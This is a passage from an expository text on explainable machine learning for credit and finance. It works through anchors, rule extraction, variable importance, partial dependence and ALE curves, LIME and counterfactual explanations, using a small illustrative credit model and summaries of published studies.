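The same rules can also belong to different categories in a taxonomy. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Banking and Financial Services* (Hanif, 2021) lists decision rules among inherently interpretable methods and global surrogates among model-agnostic ones. The Bene1 rules are an interpretable model if the lender discards the network and uses them to make decisions, but a surrogate if the network still makes the decisions.

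### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search directly for a short sufficient reason for one decision. An anchor for an applicant x is a set of conditions that x meets and that almost always leads the model f to the same decision, whatever the other variables are. Two numbers describe a candidate rule A, where z is a randomly drawn applicant:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

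coverage(A) = P(z meets A)

A rule's precision must reach a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The method selects the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach it.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. In each round it extends the current candidates by one condition that x meets. It then generates cases that satisfy each new rule and queries the model on them to estimate the rule's precision. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank and keeps the best ten for the next round. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

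For the refused applicant in the credit model, there are only four possible rules.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| High debt ratio | 1 | 0.5 |
| High debt ratio and missed payment | 1 | 0.1 |

The anchor is "high debt ratio", since it has the highest coverage of the two rules that pass.

A rule's precision depends on how the analyst draws the values that the rule leaves open. Suppose that a lender refuses applicants with a high debt ratio and ignores missed payments, but 95% of applicants with a missed payment also have a high debt ratio. If the analyst draws only from real applicants with a missed payment, the lender refuses 95% of them, and "missed payment" wrongly passes as an anchor for refusal. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the conditions in the rule and sample the rest of the row from a validation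 set. If half of all applicants have a high debt ratio, the precision of "missed payment" is then 0.5, although this sampling creates some unusual applicants.

They tried the method on data from Lending Club, an online lender, with an ensemble of 400 boosted trees. One anchor predicted a bad loan for anyone with a FICO credit score of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan when the score was from 649 to 699 and the loan was from $5,400 to $10,000. When simulated users applied anchors to new loans, they predicted the output of three models correctly 97% to nearly 100% of the time. Those who applied explanations from LIME, the local linear method, to every new loan were right 77% to 80% of the time. A single anchor covered only 17% to 29% of the loans on average.

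A study with 26 students suggests that this narrowness can help. After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students given an anchor made predictions for 43% of new cases and were right every time. Students given a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation, however, the two groups were about equally accurate on this dataset, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

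Anchors become long for cases near the decision boundary. In one example, the model gave a 57% probability of high income, and the anchor had nine conditions and would have applied to hardly anyone else. Lenders often most need a clear reason when an applicant is borderline. At the other extreme, a formal result covered in a later section shows that anchors can also be uninformative.

### One rule, local and global

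In the credit model, TREPAN extracts the rule "refuse if the debt ratio is high" for the entire population, and the anchor for the refused applicant is the same sentence. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue of explanation methods, however, describes anchors as limited to individual cases and unable to give insight into a model's overall behaviour.

As a global rule, the sentence also implies that applicants with low debt are approved, whereas as an anchor it implies nothing about them. This added claim can be measured with a different definition of coverage. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) defines coverage as the share of a class that a rule captures. The debt rule applies to half of all applicants but captures every refusal, so its coverage is 0.5 by the definition in *Anchors* and 1 by this one. Precision of 1 means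 that high debt is enough for refusal, and class coverage of 1 means that nothing else leads to it. A rule with both accounts for all the decisions, even if the analyst found it by studying one applicant.

It is best to state the claim in full, so that its scope is clear. "High debt is enough to explain this refusal" is local, "The lender refuses everyone with high debt" describes a cohort, and "The lender refuses everyone with high debt and nobody else" is global. An anchor search on the refused applicant supports the first two claims but not the global one. A second search, on an approved applicant, would return "approve if the debt ratio is low", and the two anchors together cover the whole population.

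With real models, a few anchors rarely cover every case. On a dataset about released prisoners, the average anchor for an ensemble of boosted trees covered 4.8% of cases, and ten anchors chosen for their combined coverage covered about half. A surrogate tree covers every case but sometimes disagrees with the model. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a tree three levels deep to a boosted model and reads off the rule for a single person. The tree agrees with the model on 92.1% of cases, so for the remaining 7.9% the rule would explain a decision that the model did not make. A lender can catch these cases by comparing the two outputs before sending the explanation. For letters to applicants, the gaps left by anchors are safer than the errors made by surrogate trees.

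### Fidelity to decisions and fidelity to scores

The rule "refuse if the debt ratio is high" has perfect fidelity to the credit model's decisions, but it omits missed payments, which raise the risk of a high-debt applicant from 15% to 40%. If the rule must also estimate risk, its best estimates are the group averages, 6% for applicants with low debt and 20% for those with high debt. These estimates account for only 49% of the variance in risk, and for a high-debt applicant with missed payments the estimate is half the true risk. This may not matter to a lender that only accepts or refuses applicants, but it would badly mislead one that also sets interest rates or reserves by predicted risk.

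*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules inside large networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables, requires a surrogate to pass four tests:

- Its scores must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- It must agree with the model case by case, well beyond chance.
- It must still match the model after the researchers disable the parts that the rule does not mention.

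The debt rule passes the accuracy and agreement tests perfectly but fails the score test, with a correlation of 0.70. It also passes the last test. Switching off the hidden unit h lowers the refused applicant's risk from 40% to 20% but changes no decision. This test needs access to the network's internals, even when the rule came from queries alone.

Fidelity to scores can vary greatly even with the same method. Lumadjeng and colleagues applied their directional rule to fifteen equations fitted to loan, credit card default and card fraud data. The rank correlation between the rule's scores and the full equation's ranged from 0.25 to 0.83.

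Language models can now do pedagogical extraction too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of medical risk models using only queries, taking a median of 16 minutes. Its surrogates differed from the models by an average of 0.126 in log odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. An error of 0.126 would turn a 40% risk into about 43%, and a 5% risk into about 5.6%. The same approach should work for credit models, which also predict probabilities from tabular data, but lenders' models may have many more inputs.

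All these figures come from samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite set of cases from those that provably match it on every possible input. Four queries are enough to prove a match for the credit model, but 33 yes/no inputs would give 8.6 billion combinations, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical as inputs are added.

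Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogate models with high fidelity to a neural network could still miss its advantage over simpler models. Some of these surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Agreement on the reasons

A surrogate can also match every decision while relying on different variables from the model. For example, a model might refuse applicants with high debt ratios and not use housing status at all. If all of those applicants rent and nobody else does, the rule "refuse renters" would have perfect fidelity to the model. Kozielski and colleagues therefore ask whether the surrogate relies on the same variables as the model, as well as whether it makes the same decisions. They first rank the variables by importance to the black-box model, then pass this ranking to the algorithm that builds the rules. The ranking can describe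 the whole model or one prediction, so the rules can be global or local.

*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to company defaults. Its method, DEXiRE-EVO, generates many candidate rule sets, modifies them repeatedly and selects those that best balance fidelity and readability. A measure of variable importance guides the search. For models other than neural networks, the method uses only the inputs and the model's predictions.

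The study measures fidelity as balanced accuracy, the rate of agreement averaged over the predicted classes. This matters when one class is rare. If a model flags one payment in a hundred as fraud, the rule "never flag" agrees with the model 99% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the related practice of reporting fidelity separately for each class. It also notes that the fidelity of a single rule can be measured as the rule's precision.

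When variable importance guides the rules, it matters what the variables are important for. In the credit model, an algorithm that ranks variables by their effect on predicted risk might add a missed payment to the rule for refusals, where it has no effect.

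## Variable importance and response curves, from 2001

The last two rule-extraction methods in the previous section start from a ranking of the model's variables. Two common ways to produce one come from research on random forests. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) described these models, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and consider only a random selection of variables at each split. In the same year, Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot, a curve that shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable.

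### Impurity importance

A decision tree splits applicants into groups whose members are more alike in whether they default. One measure of how mixed a group is, its impurity, is the Gini index, G = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that defaults. It is 0 if everyone repays or everyone defaults, and highest when the group is evenly divided. A split reduces impurity by

decrease = w × (G − a × G₁ − b × G₂)

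where w is the share of all applicants who reach the split, a and b are the shares of those applicants who go each way, and G₁ and G₂ are the Gini indices of the two new groups. As *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) explains, a variable's impurity importance is the total decrease from all the splits that use it, over all the trees in the forest. The method is model-specific because only trees have splits. Neural networks have their own internal measures, such as attention weights, which a later section covers.

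In the small credit model, a tree would split first on the debt ratio, because that reduces impurity by 0.0098, compared with 0.0072 for missed payments. It would then split both groups on missed payments, which reduces impurity by a further 0.0104. Missed payments therefore get the higher importance, even though the tree splits on the debt ratio first.

| | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
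| Tree that splits on the debt ratio first | 0.0098 | 0.0104 |
| Tree that splits on missed payments first | 0.0130 | 0.0072 |
| Average of the two trees | 0.0114 | 0.0088 |

The two trees make identical predictions for every applicant. Their importances differ because the importance measure attributes the interaction to the variable that the tree splits on second. If the developer let the program consider just one randomly chosen variable at each split, about half the trees would start with each variable, and the debt ratio would come first in the ranking. So a training setting can reverse the ranking without changing any prediction.

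### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one variable no longer carries information. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, describe the steps:

1. Compute the model's error on data with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the values of variable j among the applicants and leave all other variables alone.
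3. Compute the error again, without retraining the model.
4. Repeat the shuffling several times (they used ten) and average the results.

importance of j = average error after shuffling − original error

Breiman's version was for random forests and tested each tree on the cases left out of its training. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, provided a model-agnostic version, which requires actual outcomes as well as queries to the model. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor can shuffle the inputs, but it can't compute the error unless it knows which borrowers defaulted.

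Suppose that the credit model is correct, so that 40% of applicants like the refused one really do default. Its mean squared error is then 1,030 (in squared percentage points), because even a correct model cannot tell which individuals will default. Shuffling the debt ratio changes its value for half of all applicants. The prediction moves by 10 points for those without a missed payment and by 30 for those with one, so the added error is

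0.5 × (0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 30²) = 130

Shuffling missed payments changes the value for 32% of applicants and moves the prediction by 5 or 25 points:

0.32 × (0.5 × 5² + 0.5 × 25²) = 104

The debt ratio ranks first. If the analyst measured importance by counting changed decisions instead of by squared error, shuffling the debt ratio would change half the decisions, and shuffling missed payments would change none.

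Permutation importance has no sign, so, as Alonso and Carbó point out, it cannot show whether a higher value of a variable raises or lowers the probability of default. An analyst needs a response curve to see the direction of the effect.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

The partial dependence of a model f on variable j is its average prediction when every applicant is given the same value x for that variable and keeps their own values for the rest:

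PDⱼ(x) = average over all applicants i of f(x, the other variables of applicant i)

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each applicant before averaging. These individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show how each applicant's prediction would change if only variable j changed. The credit model has two different curves for each variable.

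| Variable changed from 0 to 1 | Applicants | Share | Risk at 0 | Risk at 1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | No missed payment | 0.8 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Debt ratio | Missed payment | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| **Debt ratio** | **Average (partial dependence)** | **1** | **6%** | **20%** | **14** |
| Missed payment | Low debt ratio | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Missed payment | High debt ratio | 0.5 | 15% | 40% | 25 |
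| **Missed payment** | **Average (partial dependence)** | **1** | **10%** | **25%** | **15** |

Each ICE curve is a local explanation, and the partial dependence curve, a standard global plot, is the average of these curves. An analyst who computes the average has therefore already computed every local curve. This may be why papers classify partial dependence differently. Alonso and Carbó list it among techniques for local interpretability, whereas Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe it as a way to visualise global effects.

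Averaging can hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a variable raised the outcome when a second variable was positive and lowered it by the same amount when the second was negative. They fitted boosted trees, and the partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the first variable did nothing. The ICE curves formed two groups with opposite slopes. A random forest that predicted Boston house prices showed a milder version of this pattern. Predicted prices rose with the age of the housing in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell with it elsewhere.

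They also start all the curves from zero to make such differences easier to see. If a variable does not interact with any other, its centred curves coincide. In the credit model, the centred curves for the debt ratio end at 10 and 30, so someone who has never seen the formula can detect the interaction.

### Why the rankings disagree

Missed payments rank first by partial dependence, 15 points to 14, but the debt ratio ranks first by permutation importance, 130 to 104. Both methods are global and model-agnostic, and both results are correct for the same model and population.

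The difference comes from how often each variable's value differs between applicants. Partial dependence compares everyone having a missed payment with nobody having one, however rare missed payments are. Permutation importance also depends on how many applicants' values change when the column is shuffled. Among applicants whose value changes, the average squared change in risk is larger for missed payments (325) than for the debt ratio (260). But shuffling changes the debt ratio for 50% of applicants and missed payments for only 32%.

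A lender should use the response curve to see how much a missed payment lowers an applicant's score. To decide which credit bureau data to keep buying, it should look at permutation importance, because a variable that seldom varies adds little accuracy across the loan book, even if it has a large effect on a few applicants. The phrase "the most important variable" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst says how importance was measured.

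### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence, like TREPAN, can produce impossible applicants. To compute it for an income of €1,500 a month, the analyst assigns that income to everyone in the data, including people with mortgages of €900,000, and averages the model's predictions. The model was not trained on any applicants like these, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, but they count towards the average like any others.

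In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) considers the simple alternative of averaging the predictions only for people who really have an income near €1,500. This avoids impossible applicants but mixes the effects of related variables. Suppose 36% of applicants with high debt had missed a payment, but only 4% of those with low debt. The average predicted risk would be 24% in the first group and 5.2% in the second, a gap of 18.8 points. The debt ratio itself accounts for 14 points, and the other 4.8 arise because people with high debt are more likely to have missed a payment.

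Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz − constant, from the lowest value of xⱼ up to x

In practice, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Divide the variable's range into intervals, such as incomes from €1,400 to €1,600.
2. For each applicant in an interval, compute the prediction at its upper and lower ends, keep everything else fixed, and take the difference.
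3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Each applicant's income moves no further than the edge of its own interval, so the cases stay realistic. Taking differences also removes the effect of other variables, because ALE compares each applicant only with a slightly altered copy of themselves. In the example with related variables, ALE and partial dependence both give 14 points for the debt ratio, since a yes/no variable has just one interval. The two methods give different results for variables with many values.

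ALE is model-agnostic. Its definition contains a derivative, but the analyst estimates this from differences between predictions, so the method also works on trees. It takes less computation than partial dependence. With 100,000 applicants, ALE needs 200,000 predictions per variable, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs five million.

### Correlated variables

Lenders' variables often overlap. Income, loan size, credit limit and total debt all rise together, and this affects importance rankings in two opposite ways.

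Variables that are correlated with each other can all look unimportant, even if they predict the outcome well. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that permutation importance falls towards zero faster as the number of correlated variables grows. In the paper's linear setting, two equally predictive variables with a correlation of 0.9 each have about 28% of the importance that one would have alone. With five such variables, each has about 5%. A weaker predictor that is uncorrelated with them can then rank above all five.

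Shuffling can also inflate the importance of correlated variables, because it creates the same impossible applicants as partial dependence. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) tested this on simulated data in which five variables had equal true effects. When all variables were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models agreed on the ranking. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above another variable with a larger true effect.

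One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles a variable only among applicants who are similar in other respects. Zhu and Apley report that the 2019 simulation study recommends this method, but they object that it understates the importance of correlated variables. If a model uses two nearly identical measures of debt, conditional shuffling barely changes either, so both score close to zero even though the model relies heavily on debt.

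Which error is worse depends on the purpose. A low score for a near-duplicate variable is right when a lender is choosing which variables to collect, because it could drop that variable while losing little accuracy. The same score is misleading as a description of a finished model, particularly if the correlation might not last. For example, a lender that makes large loans only to people with high incomes creates a correlation between loan size and income, which a change in its lending policy would break.

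Zhu and Apley propose an importance measure based on ALE, intended to avoid both errors. It accumulates small changes in the prediction along many paths through the data and takes the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, it ranked variables much as permutation importance and Shapley values did when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably when it did not. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* instead removes a variable's correlates before measuring its importance. This shows what the variable could contribute on its own, so a lender learns more about the data than about its model.

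Even without these problems, an importance score describes only one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici compute the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best. If the range for income is wide, a lender can say that its model relies on income, but not that predicting default requires it.

### Predicting share returns

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks for predicting monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. They used 94 characteristics of each company, along with economy-wide variables and industry labels. They rescaled each characteristic by rank to run from −1 to 1, so zero was a typical value. To measure a characteristic's importance, they set it to zero for every share and recorded the fall in R²,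 the proportion of variation in returns that the model explains.

The most important characteristics were largely the same across the models. Recent price trends ranked highest, followed by measures of how easily a share trades and how volatile it is. The linear models relied mostly on price trends, while the trees and networks used a broader range of characteristics.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu scaled the importances within each model to add up to one, which makes the models easy to compare but hides how little any of them could predict. Their best neural network explained 0.40% of the variation in individual monthly returns outside the training data, so even a characteristic with a tenth of the total importance added very little predictive power.

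The same issue arises with the two forest measures, which trading researchers call mean decrease in impurity and mean decrease in accuracy. López de Prado (2018), in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, notes that the first is computed from the training data and the second from data the model has not seen. A forest trained on 50 variables of pure noise still finds splits that happen to work on its training data. When the impurity importances are scaled to sum to 100%, they average 2% per variable, as they would in a useful model. Mean decrease in accuracy would be around zero for all 50 variables, so it is a much safer measure in a market where most candidate signals are worthless.

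### Recovering the drivers of default

Nobody knows the true importance of each variable in real loans, so Alonso and Carbó created artificial loans. The figures here are from their Bank of Spain working paper. The journal *Computational Economics* published a later version in 2025.

They generated 250 datasets with 50,000 to 150,000 loans each, an average of 71 variables and default rates of 3% to 7%. They controlled how strongly each variable separated defaulters from payers, then weakened that separation with noise, misplaced values and missing values. The sum of these four settings gave the true ranking of the variables. They trained boosted trees and a deep neural network on each dataset and ranked the variables by permutation importance and by average absolute Shapley value (SHAP), which a later section explains.

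The score below measures overlap with the true ranking, from 0 to 1. The top ten variables account for about three quarters of the weight. A random ordering of 71 variables would score about 0.19.

| Model | Predictive performance (AUC) | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | 0.558 | 0.555 |

Both methods did far better than chance but made serious mistakes in ranking the most important variables. In one dataset, SHAP ranked the second and third most important variables tenth and fifteenth. Its advantage over permutation importance was statistically significant for the boosted trees but not for the neural network.

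These scores depend on the model as well as the quality of the explanations, because they compare explanations of the model with a true ranking that describes the data. If the neural network failed to learn from an important variable, a faithful explanation of the network would rank that variable low and lose points. Alonso and Carbó suggest that the network's weaker predictions may explain its lower scores. The true ranking is also somewhat arbitrary, since it treats a 10-point increase in missing values as equal to a 10-point loss of separation between defaulters and payers.

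Correlations between variables in this test stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, so it largely avoided the problems that correlated variables would cause in real credit data. A companion article, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, gave the ten most important variables a correlation of 0.4. SHAP then ranked the variables that were truly second and third in importance third and eighth, but this result comes from a single dataset, and the article shows no permutation ranking for it.

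### One dataset and one period

An average effect depends on the population, as in the earlier example of the lender's new branch, so a change in the population can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in a recession half of all applicants have missed a payment, instead of a fifth. The average effect of high debt rises from 14 to 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 points, while the effect of a missed payment stays at 15, so partial dependence now ranks the debt ratio first. Local attributions that use a reference group have the same weakness. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) found on a real credit database that the Shapley explanation of a customer's prediction depends on the rest of the portfolio, so it can change even if nothing about the customer does.

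The link between a variable and the outcome can also change. Suppose the government introduces a payment holiday, and missed payments no longer help predict default. The true risk becomes 6% for everyone with low debt and 20% for everyone with high debt, but the lender keeps its old model. The permutation importance of missed payments falls from 104 to 0, because shuffling them no longer makes the predictions worse. Their partial dependence remains 15 points, because the model still predicts a higher risk for applicants who have missed payments. A validator who saw only the permutation importance might conclude that the model ignores missed payments, and so overlook this error. Comparing the two measures is a good way to find variables that a model should stop using.

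Variable importance is harder to interpret in market data because relationships between variables can change over time. Gu, Kelly and Xiu averaged their importances over training samples that all began in 1957 and grew by one year at a time. The average is a stable summary of six decades, but a characteristic that mattered only during a crisis would barely affect it. Shuffling an interest rate across the whole period would also pair the high rates of the early 1980s with the markets of the 2010s.

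An analyst can instead shuffle within each year and report importance year by year. Each result is then a cohort explanation for that year, and has a larger sampling error because it uses less data. A global result should be reported with its dataset and dates, since momentum may be the most important variable over 1957 to 2016 but not in the year in which someone trades on it.

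## Local surrogate models and counterfactuals, from 2016

Variable importance and partial dependence describe how a model treats a population, so they explain little about why it refused a single applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model to a complex one in the neighbourhood of one case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision.

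### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to have local fidelity, meaning that it matches "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". They also wanted an explainer to be "model-agnostic", which they defined as working for any model and treating that model as a black box. LIME satisfies both parts of this definition.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe the steps for a table of applicants:

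1. LIME generates new cases over the whole range of the data. It draws each variable separately from a normal distribution fitted to the training data.
2. It gives each new case z a weight that falls with its distance d from the applicant x: π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.
3. It submits the new cases to the model and records the outputs.
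4. It rescales the variables so that their coefficients are comparable, then selects a small number K of them. It usually does this with the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression to the selected variables. The coefficients are the explanation.

These steps approximate the solution to one problem, which is to find the simple model g that minimises

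Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g reproduces the complex model f, giving the most weight to errors near the applicant. The second term, Ω, penalizes the complexity of g. In the sparse linear version, Ω is zero if g uses at most K variables and infinite otherwise.

For text, LIME removes random words from a document instead of drawing new values. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A lender could catch a similar mistake if its explanations repeatedly included a variable that staff fill in only after a borrower has defaulted.

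### Neighbourhood width in the credit model

The small credit model shows how much LIME's fit depends on the kernel width. Suppose distance is again the number of variables on which two applicants differ, and LIME draws its cases from the lender's population and keeps both variables. The table shows the resulting fits around the refused applicant.

| Width σ | Weight after one change | Weight after two changes | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Weighted R² |
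|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Under 0.001 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 25.9 | 23.1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 0.84 |

At the narrowest width, LIME reproduces the local surrogate from the first section, with 30 points for debt and 25 for the missed payment. With an unlimited width, every applicant counts equally and LIME produces a global surrogate:

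risk = 3 + 14D + 15M

The missed payment now has the larger effect. The order reverses at a width of about 1.4, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

The global surrogate explains 84% of the variance in risk, but it predicts an 18% risk for applicants with only a missed payment, whom the model scores at 10% and approves. Anyone who relied on the surrogate would wrongly tell the refused applicant that lowering the debt ratio alone would not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this holds only if the global fit is perfect or nearly so.

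Even in the narrow fit, the two effects cannot be added to get their combined effect. They sum to 55 points, but making both changes lowers the applicant's risk by only 35, from 40% to 5%. Each coefficient includes the whole 20-point interaction, because fixing either problem eliminates it. The coefficients therefore show what each change would do alone, not each variable's share of the 40%. Shapley values, covered in the next section, divide the interaction between the variables.

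### Choosing the width

An analyst cannot find the right width as easily with a real model. Wachter and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by fitting straight lines around one point on a wavy curve, using ranges of different sizes. Some lines rose and others fell. The researchers compared the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but the best road for a long one may start in another direction.

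*BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try several widths and check whether the explanations make sense. An analyst who does this will tend to keep the explanation they expected. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small width, but this is little help to an analyst who does not know the model's shape. It also reports that researchers are still debating how to choose the width.

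Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, automated the choice of width. They found that a wider neighbourhood makes LIME's coefficients more stable from run to run but makes the straight line fit the model less well. The analyst sets a minimum R², and their method searches for the largest width that achieves it. For the refused applicant, a minimum of 0.9 gives a width of about 1.2, with effects of 22 points for debt and 21 for the missed payment. The analyst still has to choose the 0.9, but it is easier to justify than a width because it sets how much of the model's local behaviour the explanation must capture.

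*OptiLIME* also criticises the ridge penalty in LIME's standard software, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. Statisticians use this penalty for noisy data, but LIME's data contain no noise because every output comes directly from the model. In a narrow neighbourhood most cases have tiny weights, so the penalty can dominate the fit and make important variables look irrelevant.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the fidelity of a LIME explanation could be estimated and shown to the user. Users probably need this information, since *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median weighted R² of 0.545 for LIME explanations, with a fifth of them below 0.5. Grouping each variable's values into bins beforehand raised the median to 0.620, but the explanations then described the bins rather than the original values.

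### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to an input that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. This explanation can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it if the lender had the wrong income on file, or work towards a better result next time.

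In the credit model, lowering the refused applicant's debt ratio reduces the risk from 40% to 10%, and the lender approves the loan. Removing only the missed payment reduces the risk to 15%, and the lender still refuses. The counterfactual is therefore "with a low debt ratio, you would have been approved". The narrow LIME fit gave the missed payment almost as much weight as debt because it was fitted to the risk rather than the decision. An anchor also explains the decision, but it lists facts that are enough to keep the decision the same instead of a change that would reverse it.

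Wachter and colleagues express the search as an optimisation problem. For an applicant x and a desired output y′, it looks for the changed applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output is close to the desired output y′, and the second is small when the changed applicant resembles the real one. The software solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

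For the distance d, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median. If the MAD is €400 for monthly income and 5 percentage points for the debt ratio, earning €800 more is the same distance as cutting the ratio by 10 points. Adding up absolute differences also favours changes to a few variables over small changes to many, which makes the result easier to explain.

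This formula does not work for every variable in a credit file. Four fifths of applicants in the credit model have no missed payments, so that variable's median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Bankruptcies and court judgments would cause the same problem, so a lender has to scale these variables another way.

Wachter and colleagues showed how the distance measure affects counterfactuals, using a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam, earlier grades and race. For each of five students, they searched for input values that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.9 and −0.3, which were meaningless because the variable could only be 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search returned impossible grade averages, including 8.4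 and −1.6. With the weighted distance above, it changed the exam score but not earlier grades. For the two black students, it also changed their race to white.

A lender that got such a result would know that its model's treatment of those people depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant. For example, the refused applicant's counterfactual leaves the missed payment unchanged, even though the missed payment adds 25 points to the risk.

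### Which changes are possible

A counterfactual is local because it is about one applicant. The changed applicant may differ greatly from the real one, but the counterfactual is useful only if someone could actually be in that position. Wachter and colleagues consider this requirement at least as important as closeness to the real applicant. They cite image classifiers, where an invisibly small change to a picture can alter its label, apparently because the new picture lies just outside the range of real images. Similarly, a credit model might approve someone after tiny changes to twenty variables, which would not help an applicant.

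The analyst needs data about other people to explain a decision about one person. The analyst uses these data to scale the features in the distance formula and to see which combinations of values occur. For example, a large rise in income may be realistic only with a change of career, so a believable counterfactual would change both.

Data alone cannot show which changes an applicant can make. Nobody can undo a missed payment, though an applicant can wait until it is more than a year old. Changing one variable can also change others. Someone who pays off debt from savings will reapply with less in the bank, and a model that uses savings may refuse them again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal links because lenders would find them hard to model accurately and to explain to the public.

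They recommend offering several counterfactuals. If the lender's limit were 15% instead of 10%, either reducing debt or waiting would be enough for the refused applicant. The lender could report both options and let the applicant choose.

### Gradients, tree structure or queries

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with ADAM, an algorithm that developers normally use to train neural networks. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the data, whereas their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. ADAM follows gradients, which normally requires access to the weights, so the phrase "without opening the black box" describes the applicant's position more than the lender's. The search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The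 other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

Decision trees have no useful gradients, but a search can use their structure instead. The output can change only where an input crosses a value at which a tree splits, so the search can check only those values.

A counterfactual search that only queries the model works for any model. It submits altered copies of the applicant's data and keeps the closest one that the model approves. This can be quick if the lender wants only short explanations. With 33 yes/no variables, 561 queries cover every change to one variable (33) or two (528). Continuous variables and longer lists of changes require many more queries.

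A counterfactual method can therefore be either model-specific or model-agnostic. Two lenders could send applicants the same counterfactual explanation, one after inspecting every tree in its model and the other after querying a vendor's model for scores.

### Repeating LIME on the same loan

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant cases little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that LIME had several sources of uncertainty. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* then proposed two measures of how much its explanations change when an analyst runs it repeatedly on the same applicant and model.

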